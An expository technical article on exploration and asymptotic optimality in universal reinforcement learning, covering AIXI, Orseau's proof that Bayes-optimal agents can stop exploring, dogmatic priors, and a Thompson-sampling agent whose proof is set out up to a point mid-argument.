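# Thompson sampling, optimism and information-seeking exploration in universal reinforcement-learning agents

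## The learning problem and four meanings of "eventually optimal"

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error how to collect reward from an unknown environment. In universal reinforcement learning, the most general form of this problem, the agent knows only that its environment belongs to some very large class, such as all environments that a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known agent for this setting, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts with some credence in every computable environment, and more in the simpler ones. It revises these credences as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected reward under them.

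AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploration to increase its reward, and it can stop while it is still wrong about its environment. Several other agents explore more. A Thompson-sampling agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that the evidence has not yet excluded. BayesExp and Inq seek information for its own sake, in bursts. Researchers have proved, under various conditions, that each of these other agents eventually acts optimally. But "eventually optimal" has four definitions in this literature, and an agent can meet one but not another.

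### Histories, policies and environments

At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and observation-reward pairs. The *history* hₜ is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards before step t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network messages and whose observations are sensor data. A human supervisor may supply the reward, and the history is the complete log.

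A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history and action. The letter μ stands for the true environment. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, as the product of the probabilities of its single steps:

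P(h) = π(a₁) · ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁r₁) · ν(o₂r₂ | a₁o₁r₁a₂) · …

Because the next reward may depend on the whole history, environments can be much more complex than a maze or a board game. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that no finite set of states could reproduce. The agent observes nothing, and it receives a reward of 1 only when it correctly answers whether the number of the current step is "prime" or "composite".

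### Discounting, horizon and value

An endless run of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent gives later rewards less weight. A *discount function* is a sequence of nonnegative weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … with a finite sum. Write Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … for the weight that remains at step t. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of this remaining weight:

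Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k with Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε

The usual choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for a fixed γ below 1 and the ratio Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ is γᵏ. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 steps whatever the agent's age, since 0.9⁴³ ≈ 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097.

Other discount functions make the horizon grow. With γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight is Γₜ = 1/t, so the horizon for ε = 0.01 is 99t. At step 1,000, for example, the agent looks 99,000 steps ahead. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow such functions because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older, and because whether an eventually optimal agent exists depends on how fast the horizon grows.

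The *value* of policy π in environment ν after history hₜ is the discounted reward it can expect from there on:

V(π, ν, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | hₜ]

The expectation is over the futures that π and ν generate. Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues note that without this division, all values would shrink to zero over time, so every policy's value would trivially converge to that of the best policy. The *optimal value* V∗(ν, hₜ) is the highest value that any policy reaches in ν after hₜ.

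Rewards beyond the effective horizon can change a value by at most ε. A reward that matters to the agent may come only near the end of that horizon, so the agent has to follow an unfamiliar course of action for about one effective horizon to find out whether it is good. Occasional single random actions are often not enough.

### What a countable class leaves out

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment has a simple structure. In a *bandit*, the reward depends only on which of several actions, called arms, the agent chooses. In a *Markov decision process*, the next observation and reward depend only on the current action and the latest observation, which serves as the state. The usual theorems also assume finitely many states and some form of ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

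Leike makes none of these assumptions. His agent may see only part of what matters and so need a memory, like a shopper who has to remember what is missing at home. The environment may have infinitely many states, and mistakes may be permanent. A robot that has driven off a cliff cannot start again the way a player can after losing a video game.

The two remaining assumptions are that the *environment class* is countable, meaning its members can be listed one after another, and that it contains the true environment. The class of all computable environments is countable because each has a program, and a program is a finite text. Lattimore and Hutter defend this choice with the strong Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with random noise added. If the thesis holds, assuming that the class contains the true environment is only a mild restriction.

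If the class of environments is countable, the agent can give every environment, including the true one, a positive prior probability. The main proofs in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) divide by the true environment's prior probability. In a class with a continuous parameter, that probability is typically zero, so the proofs no longer apply.

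For ergodic Markov decision processes, explicit bounds limit how much reward a learner can lose by a given time. These bounds depend on the number of states and actions and the time it takes to travel between states. Leike thinks such concrete rates are probably impossible for a class as large as all computable environments, and the general theorems establish what happens in the limit but not how soon.

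### Prior, mixture and the Bayes-optimal agent

A Bayesian agent starts from a *prior* w, which assigns each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with all the weights adding up to 1. The *Bayes mixture* ξ is the average of the environments under these weights:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

After a history h the agent replaces the prior by the *posterior*:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in h. Suppose one of two arms wins with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and the agent initially considers either arm equally likely to be the better one. It pulls the right arm and wins. Its probability that the right arm is better rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the mixture now gives the right arm a winning chance of 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/9.

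The *Bayes-optimal agent* follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. That value is an average over the posterior:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

Under this formula, the agent explores when it expects the knowledge to bring in more reward later than the reward it gives up now by exploring. The formula includes no separate reward for exploration.

*AIXI* is the Bayes-optimal agent whose model class contains all computable environments and whose prior favours those with short programs. The prior weight of an environment ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so there is a version of AIXI for each universal language. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments,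 weighted by its own prior. No agent has a higher expected reward by this measure, but other agents may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is also incomputable, so it serves only as a theoretical limit.

### Forecasts come right along the path taken

How much does such an agent learn? The answer uses a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

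D(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If D(P, Q) = 0.02, there is no event at all on which P and Q differ by more than two percentage points. The distance also limits differences in value. Let P be the distribution over futures that policy π₁ generates in environment ν₁ after history h, and let Q be the one that π₂ generates in ν₂. Then

|V(π₁, ν₁, h) − V(π₂, ν₂, h)| ≤ D(P, Q)

This holds because a value is the expectation of the normalised discounted reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Let A be the set of futures to which P gives more probability than Q does. The expectation under P exceeds the expectation under Q by the most when this reward is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and the difference is then P(A) − Q(A).

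In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the *merging of opinions*. Let P be the true distribution of a data sequence and Q the distribution a forecaster believes in, and suppose that Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. Then, with P-probability one, the distance between P and Q, both conditioned on the data so far, goes to zero. The Bayes mixture ξ meets this condition because it contains the term w(μ) · μ, so it gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability.

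So for any policy π, the forecasts of an agent that follows π and predicts with ξ converge to the truth, and the bound on values implies that V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) goes to zero with probability one. The agreement extends to events about the whole infinite future. Leike illustrates this with the raven puzzle. If all ravens are black, a Bayesian who has seen only finitely many of them becomes increasingly certain that no raven of another colour will ever turn up.

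That convergence covers only predictions under the policy π that the agent follows. An agent that always goes through the left door comes to predict perfectly what lies behind it, but it collects no data about the right door and may undervalue that door forever. Its posterior need not settle on the true environment, only on environments that look like the true one along the agent's path. A Bayes-optimal agent can stay on an inferior path in this way, as the next section shows. An exploring agent tries more actions, so the convergence applies to them as well.

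### Four notions of asymptotic optimality

No policy can act optimally from the first step in every environment of a large class, because it has to find out which environment it is in. So the theory asks for optimality in the limit. Let

dₜ = V∗(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)

be the gap at step t between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy. The gap depends on the history, which is partly a matter of chance, and there are several ways for a random quantity to converge to zero. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and the weak notion, at first for deterministic environments, and Leike and colleagues consider all four.

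| Notion | What must hold in every environment μ of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | dₜ → 0 with probability one |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | (d₁ + … + dₜ)/t → 0 with probability one |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | E[dₜ] → 0 |
| Asymptotic optimality in probability | P(dₜ > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0 |

Strong optimality implies the rest. If the gaps tend to zero, so does their running average, and since no gap exceeds 1, so does their expectation. Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are the same thing here, because the gap always lies between 0 and 1 and therefore

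ε · P(dₜ > ε) ≤ E[dₜ] ≤ ε + P(dₜ > ε)

If the expectation in the middle goes to zero, the left-hand inequality implies that the probability does too. Conversely, if the probability goes to zero for every ε, the right-hand inequality implies that the expectation goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit under geometric discounting. The better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the worse arm with probability 1/3, so the optimal value is 2/3 at all times. In this bandit, strong optimality means that the probability of the agent picking the better arm tends to 1. Weak optimality means only that the better arm's share of all pulls so far tends to 1.

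Suppose a policy pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better arm at all other steps. Leike and colleagues use this schedule in a similar bandit. The policy makes ten bad pulls in the first 1,000 steps, and their share keeps falling, so it is weakly optimal here. But it is not strongly optimal, because the bad pulls never stop and the gap at each one is at least (1 − γ)/3, which is 1/30 for γ = 0.9.

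A strongly optimal policy can still make infinitely many bad pulls. Suppose the agent pulls the worse arm at step t with probability 1/t, independently at each step. With probability one it makes infinitely many bad pulls, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Yet the gap is never more than 1/(3t), so the policy is strongly optimal in this bandit. Value averages over future random choices, so a possible bad pull reduces it only in proportion to the pull's probability, whereas one already fixed by the schedule counts in full.

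Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. Leike and colleagues derive this from general facts about convergence, and the same bandit shows both directions. The powers-of-two schedule is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. It chooses arms deterministically, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, which returns to at least (1 − γ)/3 infinitely often.

For the other half, time is divided into blocks, with block n running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At the start of block n, the agent picks the worse arm with probability 1/n and the better arm otherwise, and it pulls that arm for the whole block. The expected gap during block n is at most (1/n + 1/(n+1))/3, which goes to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But with probability one, infinitely many blocks are spent on the worse arm, again because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Each block is as long as all the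 time before it, so by the end of a late block spent on the worse arm, the gap has been close to 1/3 for about half of the agent's life. The running average therefore returns to about 1/6 or more infinitely often, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

Weak optimality limits the fraction of time an agent spends in error, and optimality in mean limits the probability that it is in error at any given late time step, but both allow infinitely many serious mistakes.

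### Traps and regret

All four notions measure the gap from hₜ, the history the agent has reached, and don't compare the agent with one that acted better earlier. For example, in an environment where every reward is 0 if the first action is "left" and 1 if it is "right", an agent that goes left has fallen into a *trap*, a situation from which no later action can restore the lost value. From step 2 on, every policy has value 0 there, including the optimal one, so the gap is zero and the agent is acting optimally by all four definitions.

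When Lattimore and Hutter introduced their definitions, they pointed out that an agent that walks of its own accord into a "hell" with no exit counts as optimal once it is inside. They regard this as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that allow no return. "Optimal" therefore means something weaker here than in ordinary speech, which will matter later in discussing whether an agent that explores thoroughly survives its exploration.

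*Regret* does count the wrong turn. It is the expected undiscounted reward that policy π has lost by step m against the best policy for the true environment:

Rₘ(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π, μ]

Regret compares both policies from the first step, so the agent that went left has a regret of m − 1 or m, depending on whether the first action earns a reward. The goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that the average regret per step, Rₘ/m, goes to zero.

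Where traps exist, no policy can guarantee sublinear regret. The environment above has a mirror image in which "right" is the fatal action. A policy that goes left with probability p loses about p · m in the original and about (1 − p) · m in the mirror image, so it loses at least about m/2 in one of them. Guarantees of sublinear regret therefore need recoverability, the assumption that mistakes can be repaired. However, low regret does not require the gap to close. The agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has lost an expected 10/3 units of reward after 1,000 steps, and its regret grows only logarithmically with time.

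## Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon

A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicts, but a reinforcement-learning agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, traces the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference. The agent's predictions become accurate for the policy it follows (*on-policy* learning), but not necessarily for other policies (*off-policy* learning).

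An agent that overrates an action will take it, earn less than it expected and correct the mistake. But if it underrates an action, as with the right-hand door in the earlier example, it may never take that action and so never discover the mistake.

The same limit appears when several Bayesian agents learn about one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) shows that these agents learn to predict correctly if the truth is among their hypotheses. But they are guaranteed only to end up playing approximate best responses to their own beliefs, which can stay wrong about moves that no agent makes.

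### A safe option and an unknown one

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a prior probability of p to the case where the reward is 1. Trying the unknown option once would reveal which case is true.

Under geometric discounting, an agent that always plays safe has a value of 1/2. If it tries the unknown option and the option is good, it stays with it and has a value of 1. If the option is bad, it earns 0 for one step and then goes back to the safe option, for a value of γ/2. The expected value of trying is therefore

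p · 1 + (1 − p) · γ/2

and this exceeds 1/2 exactly when

p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 0.091. An agent with p = 0.05 expects 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.45 = 0.4775 from trying and 0.5 from playing safe, so it plays safe. The safe option gives the same reward in both cases, so the posterior stays at 0.05 and the agent plays safe at every later step too.

If the option is in fact good, the agent loses 0.5 a step for ever. Its regret after 1,000 steps is 500, although it has predicted every one of its rewards correctly. (An optimistic agent would try the option at once and a Thompson-sampling agent would do so sooner or later, at a price discussed in a later section.)

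A more patient agent has a lower threshold, 1/101 for γ = 0.99 compared with 1/3 for γ = 0.5. But the threshold is above zero for every fixed γ below 1, so there is always some p below it.

A growing horizon changes this. With γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), the current step has only a fraction 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so the loss from a one-step trial shrinks over time relative to what the agent could gain. The agent with p = 0.05 delays the trial for a while because waiting reduces this relative loss, but it tries the option by step 37 at the latest.

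Hutter proved, as Leike recounts, that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and the effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such a process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a vanishing share of the horizon as the horizon grows. No fixed number of steps is enough in the class of all computable environments.

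### Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Orseau's 2010 paper refuted this with a result that covers agents with an infinite horizon and any prior that stays the same throughout the agent's life. Orseau followed it with a journal article, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike's version of the proof uses two environments.

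In the first environment, μ, the agent can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving at step t starts a detour with no reward, which uses up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. The agent then returns to where it started. The best policy is to always stay.

Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent in μ leaves infinitely often. Each time it leaves at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. Its forecasts of what happens under its own policy converge to the truth, so its estimates of its value at these steps must also go to zero. But μ is deterministic and fits every observation, so the posterior weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever would earn 1/2 in μ, so the agent always expects at least w(μ)/2 from its best policy. This contradicts the estimates going to zero, so the agent must stop leaving after some step t₀.

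The second environment, ν, is identical to μ up to t₀. After that, leaving gives a reward of 1 for ever, while staying still gives 1/2. The agent's history in ν is the same as in μ, so it continues to stay. From then on, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is exactly 1/2 at every step, so the agent fails all four definitions of asymptotic optimality.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". At some point, the current strategy looks good enough that the agent expects a further test to lose more reward than it gains. The agent gives ν a positive prior weight because ν is computable. But as long as the agent stays, μ and ν predict the same rewards, so the evidence never raises the weight of ν relative to μ.

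In the example with the safe option, a higher p would have solved the problem. Here a different prior only changes t₀, and therefore the ν in which the agent fails. A growing horizon does not help either, because the detour grows with it.

### A prior that rules out exploration

Orseau's agent may have explored a great deal before t₀, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI with an unlucky prior may never explore.

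The construction of a *dogmatic prior* starts from any computable policy π, however bad, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It adds a penalty environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so their weights stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). Departing from π can yield reward only under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1+ε) < ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

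With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent remains 99% sure that any departure from π leads to permanent ruin, so it never runs the test that would prove it wrong. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If π gets only every third bit right, the agent earns 1/3 on average, less than it would earn by tossing a coin. But the risk of later ruin doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the current step, and in that case AIXI does learn to predict such sequences.

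AIXI could have such a prior without anyone choosing it deliberately, because its prior depends on the choice of programming language. In pure prediction this choice matters little, since changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

Leike and Hutter also calculate how many extra bits it takes to translate programs between the dogmatic language and an ordinary one. Translating an ordinary program into the dogmatic language takes at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the program for π, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short program. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic languages as unnatural, but they point out that a rule against languages that are hard to translate would only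 move the problem to choosing which language to translate from.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, so giving up Bayesian reasoning is not enough to solve the problem.

The proof uses an environment in which the action *up* gives reward 1/2 and the action *down* gives reward 0. Suppose some deterministic policy is strongly optimal. Its value must then converge to 1/2. If a run of *down* moves accounts for more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, the policy's value at the start of that run is at most 3/8, so after some step T the policy never makes such a run again. For γ = 0.9, this means that it never again goes down three times in a row.

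Lattimore and Hutter then change the environment so that, after T, a run of this length permanently unlocks a reward of 1 for going down. The policy never makes such a run, so its observations don't change and its value stays at 1/2 or less. A policy that always went down would have a value of at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4 at every step after T.

To avoid this outcome, a policy would have to keep testing forever, since a change can come after any given test. Each test would also have to last long enough. Leike describes a class of environments in which a path to a higher reward opens at some time step or never, and the agent has to walk for a whole effective horizon to find out whether it is open. A failed test rules out only the environments in which the path has already opened. If a deterministic policy keeps making such tests in an environment where the path never opens, each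 test creates a gap between the policy's value and the optimal value, and these gaps don't shrink over time.

Randomised policies can avoid this dilemma because they can always leave some chance of testing later. In the example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently at each step. If *down* ever gives a reward of 1, the agent goes down at every step after that.

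The probability that the agent moves *down* three times in a row from step t is about 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, even counting only non-overlapping runs, so with probability one the agent makes infinitely many such runs. It will therefore find the hidden reward, however late it appears. If nothing ever changes, the gap at step t is at most t^(−1/3)/2, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and goes to zero. The agent is thus strongly optimal in the original environment and in every changed version of it.

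This simple policy works only for one family of environments, and only because the run it needs is always three steps long. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that its horizon is bounded.

Lattimore and Hutter had already used random exploration to achieve weak optimality. Their agent usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step n it also has a 1/n chance of beginning a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal with probability one in every deterministic computable environment. It isn't strongly optimal, because the bursts keep recurring and its value can fall well below the optimal value during a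 burst. Lattimore and Hutter expect that AIXI would also become weakly optimal if it explored similarly.

### Whether stopping is a mistake

The Bayes-optimal agent has arguably made no error, since it acts as it should given its prior. Suppose 100 agents with γ = 0.9 each face an unknown option, and 5 of the options are good, in line with p = 0.05. If all the agents try their options, 5 of them gain 0.5 each in value, or 2.5 in total. The other 95 lose 0.05 each, or 4.75 in total. Trying is therefore a bad policy for the group, even though 5 agents benefit.

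The same reply applies to Orseau's environments. The agent considers it unlikely that leaving will become worthwhile after t₀, and to check, it would have to give up almost a whole horizon of reward. It is not asymptotically optimal because asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class, however improbable the agent considers that environment.

This defence is sound, but its strength depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that for every computable policy there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within ε of the best possible. Under one such prior, doing nothing is almost optimal. So optimality under its own prior is weak evidence that an agent is good, unless there are independent reasons to accept that prior.

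There may well be reasons to prefer one prior for a particular task, but nobody has found a prior that stands out as the right one for the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another. The ranking required a stationary distribution over the machines, and Müller found that none exists.

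Leike therefore favours asymptotic optimality, which he considers the only nontrivial, prior-independent standard that agents can meet for this problem. But he concedes that an asymptotically optimal agent can waste any finite number of steps at the start, even though discounting gives the earliest rewards the most weight.

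## Thompson sampling over whole environments

In the example with a safe and an unknown option, a Thompson-sampling agent that gives the good case a probability of 0.05 draws that case 5% of the time and then acts as if it were true. It therefore eventually tries the unknown option, which a Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs never tries.

### The algorithm

Leike and colleagues apply this idea to any countable class of environments. Besides a prior and a discount function, their agent needs a decreasing sequence of positive numbers ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that tends to zero. It repeats two steps for ever:

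1. At the current step t, draw an environment ρ from the class, with probability w(ρ | hₜ).
2. Follow an optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, which is Hₜ(εₜ) steps.

The agent keeps updating its posterior between draws, but the new posterior affects its actions only at the next draw. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/t, the agent uses an environment drawn at step 1,000 for 66 steps and one drawn at step 1,000,000 for 132.

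Suppose each draw in the example lasts 44 steps. On average, the agent draws the bad case 19 times before it draws the good one, so it chooses the safe option for 836 steps before it tries the unknown one. If the unknown option is good, the first reward proves it. If it is bad, the agent keeps choosing it until the 44 steps are over, because in the environment it has drawn, the option's next reward is 1 whatever happened before. The agent loses 22 units of reward this way, but only once. A Bayes-optimal agent that tried the option would stop after one bad reward.

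*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a short 2017 version of work by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, contrasts the two agents by what they average. The Bayes-optimal agent averages the environments and looks for the best policy in that average, while the Thompson-sampling agent finds the best policy in each environment and averages those policies. The Thompson-sampling agent therefore ignores how much is at stake. If the good case gave a reward of only 0.51 a step, against 0.5 for playing safe, it would still try the risky option on 5% of its draws.

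The algorithm seems to need a memory for the environment it has drawn, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives an equivalent form without one. Write π_T for the agent's policy, π∗(ρ) for the optimal policy in ρ, and s for the step of the latest draw, which follows from the discount function and the sequence of εₜ. The probability of action a at step t is then

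π_T(a | hₜ) = Σ w(ρ | hₛ) · [π∗(ρ) / π_T] · π∗(ρ)(a | hₜ)

The bracket is the probability that π∗(ρ) gives to the agent's actions since step s, divided by the probability that π_T gives to them. If the optimal policy in ρ would have acted differently since the draw, the bracket is zero and ρ drops out of the sum. So the agent's recent actions are evidence about which environment it drew, and both counterexamples below depend on this.

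### From medical trials to general environments

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works best while treating the patients in the trial as well as they can. For each new patient, the doctor draws a success rate for every treatment from the current posterior and gives the treatment with the highest rate. The probability that a patient receives a given treatment therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best one. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts that the method stayed obscure for the rest of the century, although bandit problems attracted much attention after Robbins formulated them in 1952. Practitioners later used it for online advertising and recommendation systems. Thompson's rule is a heuristic that does not come from dynamic programming or another standard optimisation principle,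 and the 2025 paper tries to determine what it optimises.

In a bandit, the agent draws a new sample at every step, as in the algorithm in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025). One pull is a complete test of an arm, so the agent has no reason to keep a sample for more than one step.

In 2000 Malcolm Strens applied Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes, where reaching a good result may take several actions. He suggested keeping each draw for an episode, or for a number of steps related to how far ahead the agent needs to plan, but he gave no theoretical analysis.

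Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun were the first to suggest Thompson sampling for general environments, in 2010. Their agent samples a new environment at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge with probability one to those of the optimal policy, provided that the class of environments is finite and two further assumptions hold. The first is a condition on the behaviour of the posterior that resembles ergodicity, and the second requires the environments to be similar to one another. Leike and colleagues consider both assumptions rather strong.

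Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule is a general method for mixing policies according to the posterior. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) explains that Thompson sampling for bandits is the special case in which each environment contributes its own optimal policy. The 2016 agent combines this generality with Strens's approach of following each sample for longer. Its theorem covers infinite classes and drops both extra assumptions, but it guarantees convergence in mean instead of convergence with probability one.

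### Why a draw lasts a whole horizon

In one example, a reward lies at the end of a 44-step corridor, and a single step back returns the agent to the entrance. The environment with this reward has a posterior weight of 0.05, and the optimal policies of all the other environments stay out of the corridor. An agent that keeps each sampled environment for 44 steps has a 5% chance of walking the corridor each time it samples at the entrance. An agent that resamples at every step has to draw the environment with the reward 44 times in a row, which has a probability of about 6 · 10⁻⁵⁸.

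If the corridor's length stays the same, even this agent eventually reaches the end, because its chance of doing so never falls. But under a growing horizon, longer and longer corridors can be worth walking. If the corridor takes √t steps at time t, the agent's chances of walking it, 0.05^√t, have a finite sum, so with probability one it walks the corridor only finitely often, and perhaps never.

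The numbers εₜ have to shrink for a related reason. With a fixed ε, the agent might never test what happens beyond the horizon, where rewards can make up a fraction ε of the total value. As εₜ goes to zero, the fraction of the value that a draw leaves untested also goes to zero.

### The theorem and the idea behind it

The main theorem of Leike and colleagues is that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments. The only condition on the discount function is that its sum is finite. The proof is sound at the steps where the agent draws an environment, but it has a gap at some steps between draws, which is discussed after the counterexample to strong optimality.

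Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments the agent might draw. Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment μ, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the agent can get in μ. When the agent draws one of these, it earns less than predicted and lowers that environment's weight.

The remaining environments underestimate the reward achievable in μ. Following their optimal policies may give the agent no evidence against them, since μ may behave exactly as they predict along those policies. This is how a Bayes-optimal agent gets stuck. But a Thompson-sampling agent also keeps drawing environments whose optimal policies do well in μ, because μ is one of them and its weight does not vanish. When the agent follows those policies, it receives more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted, which lowers those environments' weights.

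This argument is easy to make exact in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a lower reward than expected may be bad luck, and it is hard to say how much following a bad policy changes the posterior. The general proof therefore uses a different argument, in four steps. It fixes two small positive numbers, β for the size of errors and δ for the probability of failure.

### Step 1: the posterior settles down

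If the mixture ξ generates the data, the posterior weight of any environment is a *martingale*, meaning its expected value at the next step equals its present value. In the two-armed example, the weight of "the right arm is better" starts at 1/2. A win on the right arm raises it to 2/3 and a loss lowers it to 1/3. Both outcomes are equally likely under the mixture, so the expected weight is still 1/2.

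A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. This holds for data from ξ, and therefore also for data from μ, because ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its probability under μ.

The weight of the true environment cannot converge to zero, because under μ its reciprocal 1/w(μ | hₜ) is also a nonnegative martingale and so converges to a finite number. A standard inequality for such martingales also implies that the weight has probability at most c of ever falling below c times its prior value. For example, if μ has a prior weight of 0.05, there is at most a 1% chance that its posterior weight ever falls below 0.0005.

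This step reduces an infinite class to a finite one. From some time on, a finite set of environments, including μ, has more than 1 − δ of the posterior weight. None of their weights ever falls below some positive number w_min, and the weight of any subset changes by at most δ.

### Step 2: the likely draws agree about the agent's own future

Let F(hₜ) be the average disagreement between the mixture and the environments that the agent might draw:

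F(hₜ) = Σ w(ρ | hₜ) · D(ρ, ξ)

Here D(ρ, ξ) is the total variation distance between the futures that ρ and ξ predict if the agent goes on following its own policy. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that if ν generates the data, D(ν, ξ) goes to zero. To use this for all environments at once, take the expectation of F under the mixture. Since w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h), the factor ξ(h) cancels, which leaves

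E_ξ[F] = Σ w(ν) · E_ν[D(ν, ξ)]

Every expectation on the right goes to zero and no distance exceeds 1, so the weighted sum also goes to zero. The expectation of F under the true environment is at most E_ξ[F]/w(μ), so it goes to zero as well.

At a late step, then, F is very probably below δβ · w_min². By Markov's inequality, the environments whose distance from ξ is at least β · w_min² have a total weight below δ. The posterior may have shifted a little since the agent drew its current environment ρ. With a few more multiples of δ to allow for this, ρ is within β · w_min² of ξ with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The same is true of μ, because δ is small enough that the weight of μ exceeds 4δ.

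### Step 3: the agent tests every policy that it keeps drawing

Agreement about the agent's own future does not by itself imply agreement about the optimal policy for μ, but the two are connected because the agent may follow that policy. At every draw, each environment ν in the finite set has a probability of at least w_min. From a step t between two draws, one effective horizon extends past the next draw, so the agent has to draw ν twice in a row to follow π∗(ν) for the whole horizon. This happens with probability at least w_min².

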